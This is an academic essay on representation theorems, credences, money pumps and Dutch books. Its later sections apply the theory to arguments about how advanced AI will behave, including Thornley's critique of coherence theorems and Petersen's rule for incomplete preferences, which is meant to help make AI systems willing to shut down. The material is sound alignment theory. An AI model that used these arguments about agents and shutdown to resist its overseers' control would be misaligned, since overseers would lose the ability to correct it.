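The example matters for probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, sets out the argument from representation theorems to probabilism roughly like this:

1. An ideally rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, they maximize expected utility relative to some unique utilities and probabilistic credences.
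3. If an agent's preferences maximize expected utility relative to such utilities and credences, those are the agent's actual utilities and credences.
4. So an ideally rational agent has probabilistic credences.

People who defend the choosers in Allais's or Ellsberg's examples reject step 1. Step 2 is the theorem. Zynda attacks step 3, which no theorem establishes. It is false of Zoe if her credences are as described. He concludes that the argument is incomplete. Its defenders can stop treating credences as real, or treat only an agent's ranking of propositions by confidence as real. Otherwise they need some further reason, such as simplicity, to think that the probabilistic description is the true one.

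Without step 3, the axioms don't even require people to act on their own beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who has a glass of aged whisky. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because a puritan who maximizes expected utility could have the same preferences.

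Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem becomes useless to the argument if we weaken the conclusion to say only that rational people act as if they had probabilistic credences. Saying that someone should act as if they maximized expected utility just means that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, which is already step 1 of the argument.

### A different mind or a different scale?

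Perhaps Zoe has the same beliefs as Ann, described on another scale, just as 10°C is the same temperature as 50°F. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who had himself pressed Zynda's question of why we should privilege the probabilistic description over its rivals, considered this response in 2008. He answered that probabilism is by definition about functions that satisfy the probability axioms, and Zoe's doesn't, though he admitted this might be flat-footed. Anyone who wants to count rescaled functions as well should restate probabilism.

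Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that Hájek's answer works only if an agent's credences have just one correct numerical description. Credences are mental states, not numbers, so they can obey the probability axioms only in the sense that some probability function describes them accurately. Zoe's function might describe the same credences equally well.

Elliott compares credences to lengths. Joining a two-metre rod to a three-metre rod makes a five-metre rod. If we instead measured each rod by 10 to the power of its length in metres, the two rods would measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these numbers to get 100,000 for the joined rod. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite the laws of physics. Hooke's law, for instance, makes the force on a spring proportional to how far it has stretched. On the new scale a stretch of zero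 gets the number 1, so the old equation would wrongly give an unstretched spring a force. Zoe's peculiar rule is expected utility maximization rewritten in the same way. She subtracts each utility once to cancel the 1 that we added to her credence.

This seems right about Zoe, but step 3 still fails, because other agents who choose as Ann does differ from her in more than scale. Elliott gives a general recipe for constructing them, and we can apply it to a third woman, Rhea. Her credences are the squares of Ann's, so they are 0.01 in rain and 0.81 in dry weather. She also has an attitude to risk that isn't part of expected utility theory. When a bet has two possible outcomes, she starts with the utility of the worse one and adds the difference between their utilities, multiplied by the square root of her credence in the better one. The ticket is therefore worth √0.01 × 10 = 1 to her, as it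 is to Ann. The square root undoes the squaring, so with the corresponding rule for acts with more outcomes, Rhea and Ann agree about every act.

Ann thinks rain is ten times as likely as Rhea does, and Rhea compensates by giving more weight to chances of winning. These are different states of mind, and rain would surprise Rhea much more. Elliott's test for a mere change of scale is roughly whether fixed rules, one for credences and one for utilities, can translate the old values into the new ones without changing any preferences. Zoe passes, but Rhea fails because the translation also has to give her an attitude to risk that Ann lacks. An agent whose utilities vary with the weather fails too, because no fixed rule for utilities can depend on the weather.

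Zynda suggests that we could keep the argument by treating as real only what all the rival descriptions share, which he takes to be the agent's ranking of propositions by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. We could no longer say that someone thinks rain is much more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another person is. Nor could we explain why it takes no thought to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but some thought to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. Elliott also rejects the suggestion, using an analogy with length. When we join two lengths, we add their numbers on one scale and multiply them on another, but addition still represents something real about length when we measure in metres.

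### Defining credences by what they do

A defender of step 3 can argue that Rhea is impossible, because having a credence of 0.1 in rain consists in choosing as Ann does. Ramsey proposed, as a law of psychology, that expected value governs behaviour. He defined a person's degree of belief in a proposition as the fraction by which they multiply the goods and bads that depend on it. Savage defined "more probable" in terms of bets. Patrick Maher, whom Christensen quotes, wrote in 1993 that probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If so, probabilities and utilities that fit someone's preferences perfectly can't be wrong.

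Christensen rejects this approach but shows that it needn't rest on distrust of inner states. We attribute beliefs and desires to people to explain what they do. When someone sells a share because they are confident it will fall, we may think that their confidence partly consists in being disposed to sell. A scientist might then define credences and utilities as whatever states jointly produce preferences in the way expected utility theory describes. On this view, a credence of 0.01 that always comes with a compensating attitude to risk would be a credence of 0.1, confusingly labelled as 0.01.

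Meacham and Weisberg describe a case that such a definition can't allow. Sherlock Holmes is Bayes rational until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences stay the same, so he still prefers the plan that keeps Irene Adler safe, even though he now wants her in danger and is confident that another plan would put her there. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg admit that someone may call the case impossible, but say that this assumption needs a defence.

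The example isn't decisive by itself, because if Holmes's new desire never affects his choices, it's unclear why we should call it a desire to harm Adler. To answer this objection, we need to know what beliefs and desires do besides guide choices. Christensen gives several examples for beliefs. An athlete plays badly because she doesn't expect to succeed. Someone is sad because they think they probably won't get a job. A man becomes more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. Patients who believe they are taking an effective drug often improve, which is why drug trials control for the placebo effect. None of these effects requires a choice between options. If confidence that there is an intruder were only a disposition to bet, it would be a mystery why fear came with it. Christensen adds that we can imagine someone caring less and less about everything until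 they had no preferences left, and they wouldn't seem to lose all their beliefs.

So if Holmes is delighted to hear that Adler is in danger but still protects her, that is some evidence for Meacham and Weisberg's description of him.

They also ask what kind of claim the definition makes. If it means that real people's credences and utilities are the ones in the theorem, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we explain this by saying that they love a bargain on groceries, and count every other impulse and bias as part of their utilities too, then utility is only what remains of their preferences after we take out their beliefs.

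Someone could claim instead that the theorem's credences are approximately correct, but other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict preferences better. Or the claim could cover only people who satisfied all the axioms, but nobody has met such people, so we have no evidence about their minds. Meacham and Weisberg compare this second claim to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

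Finally, the definition could be a stipulation about how to use the word "credence". It would then be true, but anyone who violated an axiom would have no credences. Anyone who had credences would already obey the probability axioms and maximize expected utility, so the theory could never require anyone to change their mind. That is enough for an economist who only wants a compact description of choices, but not for someone who wants a theory of rational belief.

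David Lewis also thought that we should identify a person's beliefs by the role they play, but he included more in that role than their effect on choice. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, notes that Lewis wanted an interpretation of someone's mind both to make sense of their behaviour and to be charitable. Elliott connects this with how credences respond to perception and reasoning. Suppose Ann and Rhea have both read a reliable forecast that gives a 10% chance of rain. It would be charitable to attribute a credence of 0.1 to both, unless we had other signs that Rhea disbelieved the forecast. This is a better account of belief than Maher's, and it largely answers Christensen's complaint about looking only at choices. But it gives up step 3, because it allows that preferences alone don't settle what someone believes.

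### The simplest description

Zynda mentions simplicity as another way to defend the probabilistic description, and this defense has some force. If all we know about Rhea is how she chooses, we should guess that she has Ann's credences and maximizes expected utility. Otherwise, she would have to distort every probability and also have an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the distortion, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data.

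But this only helps an observer guess what someone believes. It doesn't show that a person who really had Rhea's credences would be irrational, which they would be according to probabilism. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should read Ramsey's theorem as a way to measure partial belief. He complains that decision theorists have seldom distinguished measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like. A simple interpretation may be enough to measure someone's beliefs without justifying probabilism.

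### Christensen's repair

Christensen agrees that step 3 is false, and he replaces it with a principle about rationality called Informed Preference. It says that an ideally rational agent, offered the same desirable prize for a bet on A or a bet on B, prefers to bet on B if and only if B is more probable for that agent than A. Savage used this connection to define "more probable", while Christensen treats it as a rule that people can break, as Holmes could after the blow to his head.

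Meacham and Weisberg reply that the rule doesn't lead to probabilism, because it concerns only which of two propositions the agent finds more probable. Multiplying probabilities by 9 and adding 1 preserves that order, as does squaring them, so Zoe and Rhea both obey the rule. Their extreme example is the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, which breaks every probability axiom but still obeys the rule. It turns a probability of 0 into −1, a half into 0 and 0.9 into 8, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

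The repaired argument could at most show that rational people rank propositions by confidence as some probability function would. For instance, someone who is more confident in A than in B must also be more confident in "A or C" than in "B or C" if C is incompatible with both A and B. Meacham and Weisberg find that rule more obvious than the premises meant to support it.

Christensen bases his version of the Dutch book argument on a "simple agent", who values each dollar equally and cares about nothing else. This agent's credences justify regarding bets at matching odds as fair. A credence of 0.01 in rain, for example, would justify a price of one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If bets at those prices would together guarantee a loss, Christensen concludes that there is something wrong with the beliefs that justified the prices. He has the agent value each dollar equally because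 bets that are fair one at a time may not be fair together if winning one prize makes another worth less, as a second roast duck is worth less to someone who already has one.

Rhea's credences would justify selling the rain ticket for one cent and a similar ticket on dry weather for 81 cents. One of the tickets has to win, so she would take in 82 cents and pay out a dollar. She won't sell at those prices, because she bets exactly as Ann does and wants 10 cents for the rain ticket and 90 for the other. On Christensen's view, her beliefs are still defective. The losing bets are a symptom of the defect, which people can have even if they value other things or never bet.

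Rhea's best reply is to reject the link between credences and prices. She can say that, given her attitude to risk, a credence of 0.01 justifies a price of ten cents. Christensen has to count such an attitude as one more thing the agent values, which means a simple agent can't have it. Someone who thinks a rational person may value only money and still weigh risks as Rhea does won't accept this. Christensen's premise can seem plausible even to people who have never heard of the probability axioms, but it already assumes much of what expected utility theory says about betting.

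### Credences for people who break the rules

Ordinary people don't satisfy the usual axioms, so Elliott's theorem applies its axioms to only part of the agent's preferences. The agent has to maximize expected utility only for a limited class of gambles, and its credences needn't obey the laws of probability. The agent may be less than certain of something provable, or may fail to notice that one proposition implies another and so be more confident of the first than of the second.

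A theorem like this can't support probabilism, since it allows agents to break the probability axioms. It is more useful for describing people, and it avoids the complaint that anyone with credences obeys the rules by definition. But we can learn little from it about preferences outside the part it covers. Elliott also doesn't think that preferences settle everything about credences. We can't straightforwardly infer from them even which propositions a person has credences in.

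Mahtani's *The Dispositional Account of Credence* stays closer to choice behaviour and begins with de Finetti's test. You name a rate p at which you would exchange a sum payable only if some event happens for p times that sum, before you learn how large the sum is or whether you would receive or pay it. De Finetti defined your credence in the event as the rate you would name. For a fair coin landing heads, you would presumably name 0.5 every time we replayed the situation. But for your neighbour having a tin of sardines in her cupboard, you might name 0.356, and on a different whim you might have named 0.357.

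Mahtani responds by considering the closest possible situations where you take such a test with the same evidence, preferences and powers of reasoning. She defines your state of opinion by all the rates you would name in those situations. She represents your answers in each situation by the set of credence functions that fit them, and your whole state of opinion by the collection of those sets. Some of the functions may break the probability axioms. For instance, one might give 0.4 to P, 0.3 to Q and 0 to "P and Q", but 0.8 to "P or Q".

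On this account Ann, Zoe and Rhea all have a credence of 0.1 in rain, because they would all name that rate, so Ann and Rhea no longer differ in their credence. The account doesn't make everyone a Bayesian, since other people may name incoherent rates. It has more trouble with someone who thinks gambling is wrong and refuses the test or answers at random. Mahtani would extend the account to other choices, such as whether to walk or run for a train, and says that a full functional definition would include many other inputs and outputs. If one of those outputs were how surprised people are by rain, Ann and Rhea would again have different credences.

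### Preferences as choices or as states of mind

Everything so far holds whether preferences are dispositions to choose, as the economists Okasha describes would say, or states of mind, as most philosophers think. But the two views can differ about what a person prefers. Someone might know that cockroaches are harmless but leave the room to avoid brushing one off the desk. This person prefers to leave on the first view, but on the second may prefer to stay and brush it off, and fear may have stopped them from doing so.

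Elliott takes preferences to be states of mind that help cause choices, partly because people have preferences about far more possibilities than they will ever choose between. Meacham and Weisberg use the behavioural reading, since decision theory is supposed to tell people how to act, though they think their objections work on either reading.

On the behavioural reading, an observer can test many of the axioms, and the theorem summarizes what the agent would do. In step 3, the theorist must then infer beliefs from behaviour alone. This reading also makes it hard to recognize weakness of will. If someone eats a cake they had resolved not to eat, the theorist records a preference for the cake and looks for utilities to match.

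On the mental reading, the dieter may have chosen against their own preference. The theorem then connects one part of a mind to others, so step 3 requires a smaller inference. But an observer can no longer check whether an agent satisfies the axioms just by watching their choices, and the theorem predicts no behaviour unless we add that people choose what they prefer. This reading also doesn't settle which credences the agent has, because Ann and Rhea could mentally compare every pair of acts and reach the same judgement each time.

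Whether preferences explain credences or credences explain preferences is a separate question. Elliott calls people who hold the first view constructivists and people who hold the second realists. A constructivist can take preferences to be states of mind and still treat the probabilities as a description of them, just as one can treat the utilities fitted to a language model's answers as a description of those answers. People who follow Thoma in reading preference behaviourally can accept the theorem as a summary of Rhea's choices, but to explain why she turned down the ticket, they need to know whether she thought the chance of rain was one in ten or one in a hundred.

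## A trader who lacks some preferences

Ann, Zoe and Rhea have different credences in rain, but all three satisfy Savage's axioms. Many other agents do not. The usual arguments that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off are money pumps and Dutch books. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest defence of these arguments, and constructs a money pump, or something close to one, for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

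### Paying to keep the same job

Gustafsson starts with a story from 1955. A dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and you prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges you $20 for each swap. After three swaps you are a full professor again and have lost $60, and the dean can offer you the same swaps again.

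This only works on someone who treats each offer as the last. If you know in advance that the dean will make these three offers, you can predict that you would accept the third, so accepting the second would lead you back to the full professorship. You prefer the assistant professorship to that, so you refuse the second offer. You have then paid $20 for a job you prefer to the one you started with, which is no loss by your own standards.

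Decision theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction. Gustafsson has a better pump that turns it against you. You hold the full professorship, and you know that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as you accept one:

1. Keep the full professorship and pay $20.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship.

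If you reached the third offer, you would take the assistant professorship. So the second offer is effectively a choice between the associate job and the assistant job, and you would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the associate job and paying $20 for the full professorship. You pay the $20, though you could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small payments never reverse your preferences, the dean can add more rounds and charge you over a million dollars.

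If you refused to trade, then at the third offer you would have to turn down a job you prefer to the one you have, which Gustafsson counts as irrational. He assumes that only the options still open should affect your choice, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

Gustafsson also has to assume something about when options count as the same. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, a professor who turns down the assistant job at the third offer doesn't prefer it in that situation. The preferences form a cycle only if each job counts as the same option whatever the dean offered before. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. In his view, it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been pumped, because the missed opportunity is a sunk cost. He admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The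 money pump argument therefore depends on a view of what a rational person may care about, as well as on consistency.

Most people will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you encounter. That reply is fair for judging whether preferences are rational, but it doesn't help us predict which preferences an agent will have, because an agent has little reason to protect itself against an exploiter it will never meet.

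### What a Dutch book assumes

A Dutch book against someone's credences at a single time needs no foresight, because the opponent can offer all the bets together. But someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can see that buying a ticket on each costs more than the two tickets pay. To get a sure loss, we have to assume that a person who considers each bet fair will also accept both together. Someone who buys one ticket and refuses the other has no sure loss, though their credences are still incoherent.

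The Dutch book for conditionalization is spread over time, like a money pump. Consider again the walker who has a credence of 0.2 in rain, 0.42 in clouds, and 0.43 in rain given clouds. Suppose this walker will stay at 0.2 after seeing clouds. Before the walker looks outside, an opponent sells them two tickets at prices that match their credences:

- For $42.86, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, with a full refund if the sky is clear.
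- For $9.60, a ticket that pays $22.86 if there are clouds.

If the sky is clear, the walker gets the refund and loses $9.60 on the second ticket. If there are clouds, the opponent buys back the first ticket for $20, which the walker now thinks is fair. The walker loses $22.86 on the first ticket, collects $22.86 on the second, and is again down the $9.60 that the second ticket cost.

The opponent has to know in advance how the walker will respond to clouds. A walker who also knows this can refuse to buy the first ticket or refuse to sell it back. According to *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted arguments about losses from choices made at one time but thought that arguments about choices spread over time had no validity. The paper disputes his view. If Levi was right, all of Gustafsson's pumps fail, and so does the argument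 for conditionalization.

### Thornley's list of theorems

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems. He was responding to writers on AI safety who cite such theorems, add that sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, and conclude that it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. He reviewed the results that people had called coherence theorems.

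| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Agents who satisfy the axioms behave as if they maximize expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions are probabilities on some scale | Losses and preferences |
| The Dutch book arguments | Agents who violate the probability axioms or don't conditionalize are open to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
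| The complete class theorem | Undominated rules are best under some prior | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

The assumption in the last row is easy to miss. The doctor deciding whether to treat a patient assigned a loss of 1 to one mistake and 9 to the other. A doctor who couldn't compare the two harms couldn't assign these losses, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

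Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked the completeness and continuity axioms. He accepts that Gustafsson has since given an argument for each axiom, but denies that the conclusions are theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

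Critics can object that this definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. Every theorem has hypotheses, and Gustafsson could include separability and his other assumptions among them, then prove that any agent who meets them and has cyclic preferences will pay for what it could have kept. De Finetti's and Wald's theorems connect avoiding certain losses with having probabilities, or acting as if one did. It seems reasonable to call all of these coherence theorems. But they are too narrow for the argument about AI, which needs a theorem of the kind Thornley defined, covering the whole of expected utility theory.

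A case in Gustafsson's book suggests that nobody will find a proof of the general theorem. The chooser in this case always picks the lottery with the lowest chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next worst only to break ties. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity, so no utility function represents them. Yet Gustafsson notes that nobody can pump this chooser into a sure loss. His argument for continuity shows only that the chooser would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, and he calls it "almost a money-pump argument". So if a dominated strategy means a sure loss, the general theorem is false.

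The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument that an agent that avoids exploitation will maximize expected utility, in his 2023 article *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* He concluded that the argument fails, but that seeing how it fails helps us decide how to model advanced AI.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley's main objection to the money pumps concerns completeness. An agent that lacks a preference between some options can't be an expected utility maximizer. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs also assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

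Suppose a trader has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. The trader might be indifferent, which we can test by adding a dollar to one side. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But the trader may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Gustafsson uses much the same test, because if gaps and indifference didn't respond differently to the extra dollar, replacing all of an expected utility maximizer's indifferences with gaps would change nothing in practice.

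Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The trader prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between either of them and B. In a case due to the philosopher Ruth Chang, the trader holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against the trader's preferences, but making both leaves the trader a dollar poorer. A trader who was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus, and so would refuse the second swap.

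The trader's preferences don't require either swap, whereas the professor's preferences made paying the dean inevitable. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a trader who has given up A for B refuses A-minus and keeps the album.

He also argues that the policy never makes traders act against their preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the traders can foresee the offers and their own choices. Suppose a trader has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y, and the policy rules out X because it is worse than A. This would go against the trader's preferences only if the trader preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would be worse than A too, and a trader who foresaw a choice between two things worse than A wouldn't have turned A down. A trader who can't foresee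 the offers may be left with only options worse than A, but we can blame that on ignorance.

### A pump for the cautious trader

Gustafsson rejects the policy because it violates separability. Once the trader has the album, A is no longer available, and Gustafsson sees no reason why it should affect the choice between B and A-minus. He thinks that if the trader ends up with A-minus, the mistake was giving up A. A rational trader shouldn't give up A when doing so could lead to A-minus but not to anything they prefer to A.

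This caution defeats Chang's pump, but it makes the trader vulnerable to another one. Suppose the trader starts with the egg and $2, and knows that these offers will come in order until they accept one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap everything for the album and $1.
4. Swap everything for the album alone.

At the fourth offer, the trader has no preference and might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could lead to the album alone, which is worse than the album with $1, and can't lead to anything the trader prefers to the album with $1. So the cautious trader would accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg alone and the album with $1, and the trader might choose either. Refusing the first offer could lead to the egg alone, which is worse than the egg with $1, and can't lead to anything the trader prefers to the egg with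 $1. So the trader pays $1 at the start, though they could have kept the egg and $2 by refusing every offer.

A trader who follows Thornley's policy loses nothing. If they have refused the album with $1, they won't later accept the album alone, and the same goes for the egg. They end up with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1, and they prefer neither to the other.

The dispute is therefore about whether the trader may use the past to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that you keep to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He grants that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail, but he can't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. He may be right, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI will be like. For that purpose, it is enough that an agent can follow the policy without making itself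 worse off, whether or not rationality requires it.

### Gains from filling the gaps

A trader could also avoid losses by keeping whatever they have unless someone offers something they prefer. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this wastes opportunities. They imagine sharing a pizza when both of them must agree to any swap. These are three of their toppings, with the utility of each:

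| | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function fits these preferences, because if having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both be as good as anchovy and therefore as good as each other, but the pair prefers pepperoni.

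Suppose on 50 evenings Wentworth and Lorell have mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they eat 50 mushroom pizzas and 50 anchovy ones. If they agree in advance to drop both vetoes, they eat 50 anchovy pizzas and 50 pepperoni ones. Wentworth's total utility goes from 150 to 200 and Lorell's from 200 to 250. If there were 20 offers of anchovy and 80 of pepperoni, Lorell could drop the veto with probability 1/4. On average, they would eat as much anchovy as with the vetoes, and pepperoni would still replace all the mushroom.

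Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They also list several weaknesses in their argument. Their pair is short-sighted when accepting swaps but far-sighted when making the agreement, and if the two expect different offers, there may be no agreement that both want.

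The argument does show that refusing every trade across a gap can leave an agent worse off than it could have been. But an agent can avoid this without completing its preferences. Suppose our trader holds the egg alone and knows they can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. They can plan to make both swaps or to stop at the album. They only have to avoid finishing with the egg alone, since they could have had the egg and a dollar.

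### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a general rule and proves that it works. He wrote the article partly to respond to Wentworth and Lorell, and partly to support Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to make AI systems willing to shut down.

The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require completeness, and therefore doesn't require transitivity either. Bradley requires only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. To choose, the agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded.

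Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another currently acceptable plan was strictly better earlier on. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, if it knows what choices may arise. This holds when chance determines some of what happens. For agents that use backward induction, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also shows that Bradley's rule combined with backward induction isn't enough without the condition about the past.

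Petersen argues that if the agent foresees all its possible choices, the rule doesn't gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, because the set of plans it may pick at the start doesn't shrink. This responds to the worry that after enough choices the agent might act as if its preferences were complete.

Unexpected offers can fill in some gaps in the trader's preferences. Suppose the trader gives up A for B, expecting no further offers, and then someone offers A-minus for B. The trader now has to refuse, despite having no preference between A-minus and B. But the gap between A and B remains. Petersen divides options into classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class, but cannot compare options from different classes. The egg with and without a dollar is one class, and the album is another. If preferences and comparability are transitive and chance plays no part,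 the choice always stays open between at least as many options as there are classes.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan, because the agent then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay to water.

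### What an observer could see

Both of them have a point about Chang's two swaps. A trader who follows Thornley's policy finishes with either A or B. If they finish with B, they have behaved exactly like someone who likes the album more than the egg and a dollar. Even if we repeat the offers many times and see both results, the trader could still be drawing a complete ranking at random before each round and keeping it for the whole round.

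But other offers can reveal the gap, even in a single round, if the trader doesn't expect them. Suppose the trader trades the album for the egg alone. Someone then offers to replace the egg with either the album or the egg and a dollar, and the trader takes the album. The policy allows both choices, because the trader never takes anything worse than an option they have turned down. But no fixed utilities fit both. The first choice requires the egg alone to be at least as good as the album, and the second requires the album to be at least as good as the egg with a dollar. The egg alone would then be at least as good as the egg with a dollar, yet the trader always prefers to have the dollar.

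An economist who defines preference as choice would say the trader's preferences form a cycle, while Thornley would say the trader lacks some preferences. Either way, the trader isn't maximizing a fixed utility function but has lost nothing, because they end up with the album they started with.

The observer has to assume that the trader's tastes didn't change between the two offers. The trader also has to vary what they choose when they have no preference. If they always take the album in those cases, nobody can tell their choices from those of a person who likes albums more.

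### Paying to prevent an offer

Independence depends less on completeness. Under Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent can have complete and transitive preferences and still violate independence. Like Rhea, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the next worse one, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. This is ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p, while an agent with r(p) = p² is cautious.

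Gustafsson gives a version of Allais's choices with larger prizes. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1, and $5 million has a utility of 2.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
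| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The cautious agent prefers the first lottery to the second and the fourth to the third, as many people do.

We can use Gustafsson's money pump for independence against this agent. Suppose the agent has $1 million, and there is an 11% chance that a broker will offer to swap it for a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent would accept, since that gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. Waiting for the broker is therefore equivalent to holding the second lottery in the table, which is worth 0.9901. If utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, $995,000 for certain is worth 0.995, so the agent would rather pay $5,000 now to prevent the offer. But the agent could have kept the full $1 million by waiting and refusing the swap.

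This pump doesn't assume completeness, so Thornley's objection doesn't apply to it. Gustafsson has another pump that works against the usual preferences in both Allais's and Ellsberg's examples. It assumes a weak dominance principle, and he points out that Buchak accepts a stronger one.

Gustafsson cites Buchak, among others, for the reply that paying the $5,000 is sensible because the agent can't now make its future self refuse the swap. He agrees that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences, but says the preferences themselves are wrong, since they are why the agent can't count on refusing.

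The agent could also decide at the start to refuse the swap and then keep to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this defence and finds them all implausible. If the agent still prefers the gamble when the broker arrives, it acts against its own preference by refusing. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up the ones it was defending. If it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, he asks why an old plan should matter once the reasons for it have gone.

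The first objection is the most serious, because the resolute agent has to act against a preference and Thornley's trader never does. But it is an objection to the agent's rationality and doesn't show that the agent loses anything. A resolute agent keeps the full million and, if offered Allais's lotteries, still makes the choices that no utility function fits.

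## A robot whose every movement maximizes some utility function

No utility function over money fits the resolute agent's choices between Allais's lotteries. A utility function over whole sequences of events can fit them, because it can assign extra value to keeping a plan. If we may always describe an agent this way, we can't predict anything about what it will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the fact that very capable AI won't waste its resources to predict how it will behave.

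### A hospital with a fixed budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of that prediction in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His main example is Robert, who runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100 lives.

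If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he could save 29 more lives by moving the million dollars to the machines. He could also save more lives under any other budget that accepts one option and rejects another that costs less per life, as long as the options are small enough to swap. So if no reallocation would save more lives, Robert behaves as if a life were worth some fixed amount, say $500,000, accepting every option that costs less per life and rejecting every option that costs more.

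He doesn't need to have any such figure in mind. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, every figure in that range describes his choices equally well. He also doesn't have to count all lives equally. If he thinks one child's life is worth several older people's, his spending must still fit a fixed rate of exchange between them. Otherwise, he could save more people in one age group without losing anyone in another.

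Yudkowsky shows the same thing with fruit. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she would have been better off not trading, however much she likes oranges.

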